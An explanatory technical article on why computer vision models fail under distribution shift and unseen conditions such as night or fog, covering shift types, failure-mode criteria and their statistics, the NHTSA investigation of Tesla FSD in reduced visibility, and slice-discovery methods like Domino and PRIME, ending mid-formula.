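# Detecting distribution shift and unseen visual conditions as causes of computer vision model failure

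## Vision models, target images and the kinds of change between them

A computer vision model is a program that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the object in the picture or the outline of every car in a street. Nearly all current models are neural networks. Their developers collect many images with the correct answers, or labels, rather than writing rules for recognising a car. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The network tends to do well on images like the ones it was trained on and often does worse on others. Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data on which people later use the model. It is a common explanation for failures of vision models, but it is easy to assume too quickly, because a model can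 also get a familiar object wrong in good light.

### A street-scene model after dark

Cityscapes, a collection of street images taken from a moving car, is a convenient running example because its makers recorded what they left out. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, report recording in 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and fall. They deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought needed their own datasets. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* adds that all the images were taken in daytime, in good or medium weather. A model trained only on these images therefore has no examples of streets at night.

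*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides images for testing that model at night and in bad weather, with 1,006 from Swiss roads at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. The images are labelled with the same classes as Cityscapes, so a Cityscapes model can be scored on them directly, and it does much worse than on Cityscapes itself. Sakaridis et al. also drove each route again in "normal conditions" (daytime and clear weather) and used GPS to pair every image with one of the same place. Besides being darker, the night images differ from Cityscapes in country and camera. The camera's position also varied within *ACDC*, since it was in front of the windshield at night and behind it in fog.

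The network learns from the training set, which has 2,975 images in Cityscapes. Developers use a validation set of 500 images to guide choices while building the model, and a test set of 1,525 images, held out of training, to measure the finished model. The target set is the images that people use or examine the trained model on, here the night and fog images.

A good score on the held-out set does not guarantee a good score on the target set, because the average over a fair sample estimates only the average over the population it came from. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a contract about future data from the training distribution. They trained the same networks repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and got models with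 equivalent held-out scores that behaved quite differently on images altered or selected to stress them. So a buyer may not be able to tell from held-out scores which of two models will work better at night. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) draws the same conclusion and adds that a high score on shifted data can itself be accidental.

Lighting matters even within Cityscapes, though a single average score hides its effect. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and scored it on different parts of the test set. City size and region changed the score by less than 1.5 percentage points, but the network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, which the team attributed to the softer light of cloudy autumn days.

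### What the models put out and how people score it

In classification, the model picks one label for the whole image from a fixed list, and the usual measure is accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and labels it. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel. The Cityscapes version of this task has 19 classes, including road, person, rider, car and sky.

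Accuracy works badly for segmentation because most of a street image is road, buildings and sky. The standard measure is intersection over union:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For the class "person", TP counts the pixels that the model correctly marks as person, FP those it wrongly marks as person, and FN the person pixels it misses. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image and the model marks 900 pixels as person, 700 of them correctly, then TP is 700, FP is 200 and FN is 300. The IoU is 700/(700 + 200 + 300), or about 0.58, but pixel accuracy is still above 99.9% if the rest of the image is correct. In practice, researchers add up the counts over the whole test set and average the IoU over classes. Detection applies IoU to the areas of the predicted and true boxes, and a predicted box typically counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU passes a threshold such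 as 0.5.

Behind each answer stands a set of numbers. The network computes a score z for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into values that are positive and add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model predicts the class with the largest p, and that value is the most common measure of its confidence. Entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, uses the p values of all classes. With 19 classes, it ranges from 0 when one class has p = 1 to ln 19 ≈ 2.94 when all classes have equal p.

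The formula does not guarantee that these numbers match the probability of being right. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on shifted data, measured calibration on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and on two shifted sets, one of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and one of cells under a microscope. The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger on both shifted sets than on ImageNet.

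Low confidence can also be the correct response to an image that holds too little information. Parts of a night image, for example, are unreadable even to people. Sakaridis and colleagues' annotators first left these pixels unlabeled, then labeled what they could using the paired daytime image and the video. The team kept a mask of the pixels whose labels changed.

Before computing its final scores, the network represents the image as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Images that the network treats alike have embeddings that are close together, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, extends this to language with an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Training raised the similarity between the embeddings of each picture and its own caption and lowered it for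 mismatched pairs. As a result, one can measure how close a photograph is to the sentence "a street at night" without training a separate model to recognise night.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the image and Y for its correct label, which may be a word or a whole map of pixel classes. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of meeting a certain image together with a certain label. It factors in two ways:

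P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) describes which images occur, and P(Y|X) how likely each label is for a given image. P(Y) describes how common each class is, and P(X|Y) what members of a class look like. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as a difference between the joint distributions of the training and target data. This definition is too broad to be useful by itself. D2L's textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the images stay exactly the same, but everything that used to count as a cat now counts as a dog. Unlabelled target images could not reveal this shift. Researchers therefore single out cases in which one factor of the joint distribution changes and the other stays fixed, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists in a table.

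**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The distribution of images changes, but the correct label for any given image does not. For example, nightfall makes street images darker, but a car in them should still be labelled a car. The dataset survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a cleaner example, in which versions of Cityscapes add synthetic fog or rain to the original images, so the weather changes while the street and labels stay the same.

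A model can fail even when the correct answers have not changed, because it learned from a finite sample. As Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) explain in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, training favours whatever simple rule works where training images are plentiful, and that rule may work poorly elsewhere. If the target set has more cloudy days than the training set, developers can retrain with each image weighted by P_target(x)/P_train(x), so that cloudy images count more. If the training set has no night images, the denominator is zero for those images and there are none to reweight, so any success at night depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

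**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it, then used during an outbreak. More patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

The second half of that definition matters, and papers sometimes drop or blur it. Liu and colleagues' overview mentions only the change in Y. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states the condition correctly and then says that the relationship between features and labels does not change, which is true of P(X|Y) and generally false of P(Y|X). Bayes' rule shows why, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lays out:

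P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and in 1% of those without. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.0008/(0.0008 + 0.00999), about 7%. At 5% prevalence, the probability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0095), about 81%, so the more likely diagnosis for the same image changes from no pneumonia to pneumonia. This doesn't happen when an image admits only one label. A sharp photograph of a bus shows a bus however rare buses are, and D2L points out that for such images the covariate and label shift assumptions can both hold.

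**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), in the pure case with P(X) unchanged. For example, Cityscapes has separate classes for "person" and "rider". If the annotators of a target set had counted cyclists as persons, a Cityscapes model would lose points on every cyclist even though the images contained nothing unusual. Dombrowski and colleagues give a medical example, in which a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia might be labelled COVID-19 after 2020.

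### Unseen classes and unseen conditions

For a model trained on Cityscapes, a camel on the road at noon belongs to an unseen class, a kind of object that has no training examples and is not among the model's 19 classes. Softmax values always add up to 1, so the model must divide its confidence among classes that are all wrong for the camel. A car on the road at midnight belongs to one of the 19 classes but appears in an unseen condition, meaning lighting, weather, viewpoint, camera or style that was absent from the training images. A camel on the road at midnight combines an unseen class with an unseen condition.

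*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes "semantic shift", which brings new classes, from covariate shift. It expresses semantic shift as a change in P(Y), but that formula also describes label shift, a change in how common the known classes are. The two need to be separated because Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift requires every target class to occur in the training data, so it does not apply to unseen classes.

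The difference also affects what a score measures. ACDC gives objects outside the 19 classes a fallback label, and the evaluation ignores their pixels, so labeling a camel as a wall would not lower a model's score.

### Which way causation runs

Medical imaging has a more careful vocabulary for these changes because hospitals often change scanners and patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly and which the image X measures imperfectly. The paper also distinguishes causal tasks, where the image causes the label (image → label), from anticausal tasks, where the label causes the image (label → image). The test is whether digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a brain scan would have changed the outline a radiologist draws on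 it by hand, so predicting that outline is a causal task. Predicting the laboratory result of a skin biopsy is anticausal, because the disease produces the appearance of the skin and editing the image would not have changed the result.

Their five types of shift follow from the direction and from which part of the process changes. They say the general names in the last column correspond only roughly to these types.

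| Type | Direction | What changes | Example | General name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | causal | the anatomy, Z | older patients | covariate shift |
| Annotation shift | causal | the label for a given image, Y given X | a new labelling policy | concept shift |
| Prevalence shift | anticausal | how common each label is, Y | more sick people among those scanned | label shift |
| Manifestation shift | anticausal | the anatomy for a given label, Z given Y | a disease that affects the body differently | conditional shift |
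| Acquisition shift | either | the image of a given anatomy, X given Z | another scanner or resolution | domain shift |

The scheme also applies to street scenes if Z stands for the street itself. Moving from Hamburg to Zurich is then a population shift. Nightfall is closer to an acquisition shift because the street stays the same while its image changes, and ACDC's paired images come close to holding Z fixed. Dombrowski and colleagues classify acquisition shift as covariate shift because it alters X. That seems reasonable for the legible parts of an image. But a dark smear that is nearly always a shadow by day may well be a pedestrian at night, so P(Y|X) has also changed for that smear.

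The causal direction determines which factor an engineer can expect to stay the same. Castro and colleagues assume that how often a cause occurs carries no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect. In a causal task, P(X) can therefore change while P(Y|X) stays the same, and a model that has learned P(Y|X) well remains valid wherever the training images cover the new ones. In an anticausal task, P(X|Y) stays the same when P(Y) changes, and the model needs correcting by the ratio of new to old class frequencies. In Lipton and colleagues' example, someone who assumes covariate shift during an epidemic will keep treating a cough as harmless when it has become a good sign of pneumonia. Neither annotation shift nor manifestation shift has a general correction without strong assumptions about what changed, and annotation shift may require labelling data again.

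Castro and colleagues classify segmentation as a causal task. They also infer that unlabelled images should offer it little fundamental benefit, because P(X) alone carries no information about P(Y|X). They say this conclusion may be controversial and ask for experiments.

It is not always easy to establish whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Lipton and colleagues treat object recognition as anticausal, since objects cause images, while Castro and colleagues look at where the label came from and would call the same task causal if a person labelled the picture by eye. ACDC mixes the two. Its annotators labelled most pixels from the night image, but they could label some only from the daytime one, and editing the night image would not have changed those labels. Radiology reports pose the same difficulty, because a label extracted from one may reflect the scan or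 a blood test that the radiologist had also seen.

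## When a visual condition counts as a cause of failure

Someone who says that a vision model failed because of the dark may mean that it does worse on night images in general, that night explains why its score fell once it was in use, or that it would have labelled a particular street correctly by day. Comparing average scores can establish only the first of these claims.

### Two rules for picking out a failing condition

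Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, start with a trained model, a target set and a long list of sentences such as "an image taken at night". Let ω_avg be the model's average performance over the whole target set and ω_s its average over the images that sentence s fits. The sentence describes a failure mode if

ω_s < ω_avg − β

where β is a margin that the user chooses. A larger β leaves fewer and more severe conditions. The rule works for any task that gives each image a score, and the team uses it as the answer key for methods that search for such sentences automatically. In their experiments, β was 0.2 standard deviations of the score. For a classifier that is right on 80% of images, each image scores 1 or 0, the standard deviation is 0.4, and β would be 8 percentage points.

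In medical imaging, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, instead compare images that have an attribute with images that lack it:

e(S_y,attr) ≫ e(S_y,¬attr)

Here e is the error rate, and both groups contain only images of class y. The sign ≫ means "much greater" and sets no fixed margin, although the paper's experiments used a minimum accuracy gap of 10%. Using a single class keeps differences in the mix of classes from being mistaken for an effect of the visual condition. For example, if a classifier makes more errors on pedestrians than on cars, and the night images happen to include a larger share of pedestrians, darkness will appear to cause errors even if it has no effect.

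The rules also differ in what they compare the group with. If a share p of the target images has the condition, then

ω_avg − ω_s = (1 − p)(ω_¬s − ω_s)

where ω_¬s is the average over the images without it. Take a model that gets 85% right by day and 60% at night. If a fifth of the target images are from the night, the average is 80% and night falls 20 points below it. If nine tenths are, the average is 62.5% and night falls only 2.5 points below, so with β at 5 points it no longer qualifies. The model is just as bad at night in both cases.

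This may be why fog gave mixed results for Csurka and colleagues, who tested a Cityscapes model on three sets of street images. Fog met the threshold on WildDash 2, a collection of difficult driving scenes, and on IDD, which comes from Indian roads, but narrowly missed it on ACDC. Much of ACDC shows night, rain and snow, so the model's average there is already low. An engineer looking for the worst part of a particular target set can reasonably use the average, but comparing foggy images with clear ones is a better way to learn whether fog harms a model.

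### Night, fog and blur in one target set

Suppose a model labels 1,000 street images and gets 800 right. With β at 5 points, a condition qualifies if accuracy on its images is below 75%. Night qualifies, because the model gets only 120 of 200 night images right (60%). Fog does not, at 78 of 100. Motion blur qualifies at 62 of 100, but 80 of the 100 blurred images are also night images, which is unsurprising because cameras need longer exposures in the dark. Splitting the images by both light and blur gives these counts:

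| | Blurred | Sharp | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | 74 of 120 (61.7%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Day | 16 of 20 (80%) | 664 of 780 (85.1%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| All | 62 of 100 (62%) | 738 of 900 (82%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Accuracy is 20 points lower on blurred images than on sharp ones overall, but only 4.2 points lower at night and 5.1 points lower by day. If the model were as accurate on blurred images as on sharp images in the same light, it would get 80 × 0.617 + 20 × 0.851, or about 66.4, of the 100 blurred images right. It actually got 62, so blur accounts for about 4.4 points of the gap. The other 15.6 points arise because most blurred images are night images.

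Most of the difference between night and day remains under the same check. Among sharp images, the model scores 23.5 points lower at night than by day, compared with 25 points lower among all images. Which figure is right depends on the question. If darkness causes blur by forcing longer exposures, the blur is part of the harm from darkness, and 25 points is the better figure for the total.

A similar mix-up occurred in an experiment by Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, who trained a chest X-ray classifier after deliberately flipping the labels of 30% of the positive frontal images. When they searched the patients' records for words typical of the failing images, "portable" kept coming up. The flipped labels had caused the failures, and "portable" appeared because it marked frontal X-rays. The researchers knew this because they had planted the fault, but an auditor without that knowledge might have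 blamed portable machines.

### Association, contribution and restoration

**Association** means that the model does worse on images with the condition. Showing it requires target images with correct labels, a record of which images have the condition, and enough images to rule out chance. In the example, both night and blur are associated with failure. An engineer who knows this can warn users about night or collect more night images, even without knowing exactly why the model does badly on them.

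**Contribution** means that the condition accounts for part of a drop between two scores. Suppose the model scored 90% on held-out daytime images and 80% on a target set of day and night images, a drop of 10 points. If it had done as well on the target set's night images as on its daytime images, it would have scored 85% on the set, so night accounts for 5 points. The other 5 must come from something that also affects daytime images, such as a new camera.

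With lighting held fixed, blur reduces the model's correct answers by only about 4.4 per 1,000, or less than half a percentage point. Even that might explain none of the drop. If a tenth of the held-out images were also blurred and blur did the same harm there, it would have lowered both scores equally. Showing that a condition contributed to a drop, and is not just associated with errors, therefore requires knowing how common it is in both sets and comparing images that are otherwise alike. Dividing a drop among several overlapping changes requires further assumptions.

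**Restoration** means that the model would have given the right answer if the condition had been absent. This is a claim about a particular image, but average accuracy only puts bounds on how many images it is true of. The model gets 80 of the 200 night images wrong. If it would get 85% of the same scenes right in daylight, it would still get 30 wrong. Daylight would therefore correct at least 50 of the 80 failures, but we can't tell which ones from the averages.

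Running the model on the same scene with and without a condition directly tests whether removing the condition restores performance. ACDC's paired images come close to this, although the traffic changes between drives. Another way is to edit the condition out of the image and run the model again, provided that the edit changes nothing else that affects the model's output.

Restoration can also hold when a condition is barely associated with failure. In the example, the model is almost as accurate on fog images as on the rest, but it gets 22 of them wrong, and it might get some of those right without the fog.

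### Unseen conditions and failing conditions

None of these claims requires the condition to be missing from the training set, since a model may fail on a condition that appeared there thousands of times. It may also perform well on a new one.

Cityscapes has no rickshaw class, and its mostly German streets are unlikely to contain the motorised rickshaws common in India. Yet "an image with rickshaw on the road" does not qualify as a failure mode on IDD. The rule scores whole images, and a rickshaw may fill only a small part of one, so the model can mislabel the rickshaw and still do about as well on that image as on others.

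Traffic lights give the opposite result. They are one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, but "an image of traffic lights" qualifies as a cause of failure on both WildDash 2 and IDD. The model may be failing on something other than the lights, since "an image of a traffic jam" qualifies on the same two sets and busy junctions tend to have both traffic lights and traffic jams.

The rickshaw sentence qualifies as a failure mode on ACDC, even though the dataset's images come from Swiss roads, where there can't be many rickshaws. It probably qualifies because it was matched to images that it doesn't really describe. Anyone using the threshold rule has to decide which images each sentence fits, and mistakes at that step can produce a failure mode for an object that isn't in the dataset.

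The X-ray experiments show other ways for a model to fail on something it has seen:

- In the label-flipping experiment, the model had plenty of frontal images, but many had the wrong label.
- For a classifier of enlarged hearts, the researchers made side views only 2% of the positive training images. The failing condition was rare but not absent.
- For a classifier of collapsed lungs, they arranged the training data so that tubes and other devices appeared mostly in patients without the disease. Both the devices and the disease were in the training set, but the model could learn to treat a device as a sign that the lung was fine.

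Calling any of these conditions "unseen" would lead an engineer to try the wrong remedy. For example, adding more frontal X-rays would not help much if their labels were just as unreliable.

A condition can also be unseen and harmful without meeting the threshold. Fog in ACDC did not meet it, but the fog images were compared with other ACDC images, many of which were also difficult. The model might still do much worse in fog than on the clear daytime images of Cityscapes.

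### Small groups and many candidates

The threshold rule treats an average over 20 images like an average over 2,000. For an accuracy a measured on n images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n)

For the night images in the example, this gives 53% to 67%, entirely below the 75% threshold. Fog did not qualify, but its interval of 70% to 86% includes 75%, so the data do not rule out that it should have.

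The comparison between blurred and sharp images at night is even less certain, with a difference of 4.2 points and an interval from about −10 to 18. These 200 images are too few to tell whether blur does considerable harm at night or none. Splitting a target set to separate two conditions leaves fewer images in each group, which makes the estimates less certain.

Suppose that 20 of the images show tunnels and the model gets 14 of them right. Its accuracy on tunnels is 70%, so they qualify, but the interval runs from about 50% to 90%. If tunnels made no difference and the model had an 80% chance of being right on each image, it would still get 14 or fewer right about 20% of the time. With 100 images, the chance of falling below the threshold by luck is about 9%.

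These chances add up when there are many candidates. With a list of 100 harmless sentences that each fit 20 images, an engineer should expect about 20 of them to qualify by luck. The definition by Csurka and colleagues makes no allowance for group size or for the number of sentences. One simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, it replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 3.48:

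| Condition | Images | Accuracy | 95% interval | Interval allowing for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 200 | 60% | 53–67% | 48–72% |
| Motion blur | 100 | 62% | 52–72% | 45–79% |
| Fog | 100 | 78% | 70–86% | 64–92% |

Night still lies below 75%, but blur no longer does. The correction is too strict when many sentences describe nearly the same images. Csurka and colleagues had a language model write a larger list, and it produced "mesmerizing moonlight", "spellbound starlight" and "miraculous midnight", which are too similar to count as three separate hypotheses. An alternative is to search for failing conditions in one half of the target set, then use the other half to test the few that were found.

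The intervals also assume the images are independent. Frames from the same drive often show the same street and cars, so 100 of them may contain much less information than 100 unrelated photographs.

Small groups are also a problem for automatic searches. The X-ray team used test sets of 300 images, 60 of which belonged to the group they had designed to fail. In more than half of the runs of the flipped-label experiment, a search using only the scans' metadata found no valid failing group. Raising the group's share from 20% to 30% improved the results for every type of data they tried.

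### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

Outside a benchmark, even an association between a visual condition and failure can be hard to establish. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives the car while a person supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view is not clear enough.

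In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), cites four crashes in sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions with FSD switched on. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Transport Topics (2026) reported could provide the basis for a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death, according to its closing summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software did not detect the impaired visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's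 answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The new phase covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

The nine crashes alone cannot show that FSD crashes more often in poor visibility, because NHTSA selected them for poor visibility. Comparing crash rates would require the number of miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust, as well as its miles and crashes in clear conditions. The count may also be too low, since Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly. An association is still quite plausible, because the investigators found that the cameras' performance, as well as the visibility, had deteriorated before the crashes.

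NHTSA sought better evidence in a July 2, 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which requested the monthly mileage for each driving mode. That would not be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog, because the request does not separate miles by visibility. A more useful request is for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would allow a direct comparison of the system's performance with and without each condition.

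The published documents do not support a claim of contribution. They don't give separate crash rates for clear and poor visibility, so there is no measured change in crash rate to divide among possible causes. Fog also makes driving harder for people, and some of these crashes might have happened with a human driver.

The closest evidence on whether clear air would have prevented the crashes is Tesla's own analysis, which found that an update to the degradation detection system "may have affected" three of the nine. That is much weaker than a finding that the update would have prevented them, and the update changes the detection system rather than the visibility. NHTSA at first alleged a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but since March 2026 it has alleged a failure to detect the problem and warn the driver. Whether that alleged defect caused a crash depends on whether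 an earlier warning would have given the driver time to act.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The July 2026 letter asks whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash. Outsiders cannot easily judge it, because Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep marked parts of a presentation on the technique confidential.

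These documents do not show that glare, fog or dust was missing from Tesla's training data. NHTSA calls these conditions relatively common and has asked how many examples of them were in the data for the degradation detectors. If fog hides a car completely, more training images will not make the car visible. Ordinary darkness is largely outside the investigation, because the letter's definition covers only conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear" and, according to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness.

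The case was still open on August 6, 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the letter's 24 requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The postponed answers include the crash-by-crash assessment, which is the most relevant to restoration. The mileage, detection distances and counts of training examples were still due on August 12.

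## Finding groups of images on which a model fails

Once the target images have labels, an engineer can easily list the ones a model got wrong. In the earlier example, the model failed on 200 of 1,000 street images, but a list of those failures would not show that 80 were night scenes. The engineer could check night, fog and blur only because someone had recorded which images had them. Slice discovery automatically searches for groups of images on which a model fails, called error slices, without such a record.

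Most methods represent each image by an embedding, group the images by both content and error, and rank the groups by how badly the model does on them. They then name each group or leave the naming to a person. The methods group by both because error alone would put every misclassified image together, whatever it shows, and content alone might produce a group, such as buses, that the model labels correctly.

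### Clustering by content and error

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that researchers still use as a standard comparison. Domino compresses each image's CLIP embedding to 128 numbers and assumes that the image belongs to one of 25 hidden slices. Each slice j has an average embedding with some spread around it (a Gaussian), a distribution over correct labels and a distribution over the model's predictions. For images with embeddings z_i, labels y_i and predictions ŷ_i, Domino looks for the slices that maximise

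Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) P(z_i|S_j) [P(y_i|S_j) P(ŷ_i|S_j)]^γ

It does this by estimating how likely each image is to belong to each slice, refitting the slices to their likely members, and repeating.

The exponent γ sets the trade-off between finding coherent slices and finding slices on which the model fails. At γ = 0, errors have no effect and the formula describes ordinary clustering by content. At high γ, it groups images by label and prediction, for example putting buses that the model classified as trucks in one group.

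Suppose the model classifies a bus at night as a truck. The image could be assigned to a slice of night scenes or a slice of misclassified buses, and its embedding fits the night slice 1,000 times better. The combination of label "bus" and prediction "truck" has probability 0.05 in the night slice and 0.81 in the other, a ratio of about 16 in favor of the misclassified buses. With γ = 1, the night slice is still the better fit overall, by about 60 to 1. With γ = 10, the ratio of 16 is raised to the tenth power, about a trillion, so the image is assigned to the misclassified buses.

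Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which is less extreme than it looks because differences in fit also multiply across 128 dimensions. They advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them.

Domino ranks slices by the gap between each slice's mix of labels and its mix of predictions, Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|. This can miss a bad slice. If half the images are cats classified as dogs and half are dogs classified as cats, every prediction is wrong, but the two mixes are identical, so the gap is zero. Domino makes such slices less likely by starting each slice from images that share one combination of label and prediction.

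To test Domino, the team planted failures in 1,235 classifiers of photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Some classifiers had a subgroup that made up only 1–10% of its class, some had a misleading correlation in their training data, and others had wrong labels on up to 30% of a subgroup. Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The usual score in such tests is Precision@10, the share of a found group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted group.

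On photographs, CLIP embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher than embeddings from the final layer of the classifier under examination. One likely reason is that a classifier may not clearly represent a property, such as the time of day, that matters little for its task.

Medical images come with other information that a method can embed. Liu and colleagues, whose planted X-ray failures appeared in the previous section, gave Domino's mixture model the radiologist's report and the scan's metadata as well as the image. These are some of their average Precision@10 scores:

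| Information used | Misleading correlation | Rare side views | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No grouping (all errors together) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Using everything was never the best choice. Metadata did so well on side views because it includes the view, so a hospital with that metadata could compare front and side views directly, without slice discovery.

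With flipped labels, image-only grouping did no better than no grouping. Liu and colleagues explain that the wrong labels also raised the error rate on healthy patients, and that the mixture model favours large clusters, so it missed the small planted group. In a single preliminary run, they clustered only the misclassified images within each class, which more than doubled precision for every input except metadata alone.

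### Familiar things in rare combinations

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and another property that holds in the training data but does not define the label. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model can score well on it by recognising the background instead of the bird, but then tends to fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. It also shows that a search for groups on which a model fails can start without training images, by finding the words that most strongly activate each class in the model.

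A model may fail on photographs of ducks on grass even if it has seen many ducks, plenty of grass, and some ducks on grass in training. Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the training and target data come from the same distribution, so the failures in their formal setting arise without any distribution shift. If the target set contains a larger share of ducks on grass than the training set, that shift will lower the model's average accuracy, but it only makes an existing weakness more visible.

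Domino often did worse on planted correlations than a plain confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gives each answer for each true label. A two-class example shows why. Suppose 900 landbirds are on land and 100 are on water, and a model mistakes 1% of those on land and 40% of those on water for waterbirds. The matrix's cell for "landbird called waterbird" then holds 49 images, 40 of which show water, so anyone who looks through them will probably notice the water.

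### Starting from tags or concepts

Clustering can produce groups that nobody can describe. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, avoid this by describing the images first. A tagging model attaches words such as "grass", "white" or "night" to every image. For each class, PRIME then tries every combination of up to four common tags and keeps a combination if it meets these conditions:

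- Enough images have all the tags, for example at least 30.
- The model's accuracy on them is well below its accuracy on the class, for example by 30 percentage points.
- Every tag is necessary. Dropping one from a pair must raise accuracy by at least 10 points, from a set of three by 5, and from a set of four by 2.5.

A classifier trained on Living17, a set of animal photographs, correctly classified 86% of ape images but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". On images that PRIME had not searched, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55–56% with any two and 69–73% with any one.

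Such a check matters because 100 tags allow about 4 million combinations per class, and some will have low accuracy by chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) report that 86% of the 132 failure modes found in Living17 still showed an accuracy drop of at least 25 percentage points on unseen images. One of the 132 was wolves tagged "night", which the model classified with 44% accuracy, compared with 84% for all wolves.

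They argue against clustering because images with nearby embeddings need not share describable properties. In CelebA, which has 40 tags per portrait, they compared the CLIP distance between portraits sharing at least five tags with the distance between random portraits. The portraits with shared tags were further apart 34% of the time. This is a fair reason for caution about clusters, but the comparison weights minor and major tags equally, and Domino groups images by error as well as by distance.

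Tagging introduces its own errors. The 2023 version describes one failing group as white foxes in a zoo, but the 2024 version describes it as foxes in a zoo where something white is present, because the tagger does not indicate which object is white. Another failing group consists of images labelled as cats but tagged "bengal tiger" and "walk", on which the model's accuracy is 29%. If the tiger tag is right, these are tigers in a class meant for domestic cats, and wrong labels may explain the low accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that PRIME depends on its tagger and works less well in specialised fields, though they expect taggers for medical images to be developed.

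There is a deeper objection to both approaches. CLIP and the tagger are separate from the failing model, so their descriptions may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, therefore work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts ("medium size", "lake") and then predict the label from those concepts alone. For each concept i, they set its value to absent and then to present, and measure how far the predicted label distribution ŷ moves:

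T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) KL(ŷ with c_i = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i KL(ŷ with c_i = 1 ‖ ŷ)

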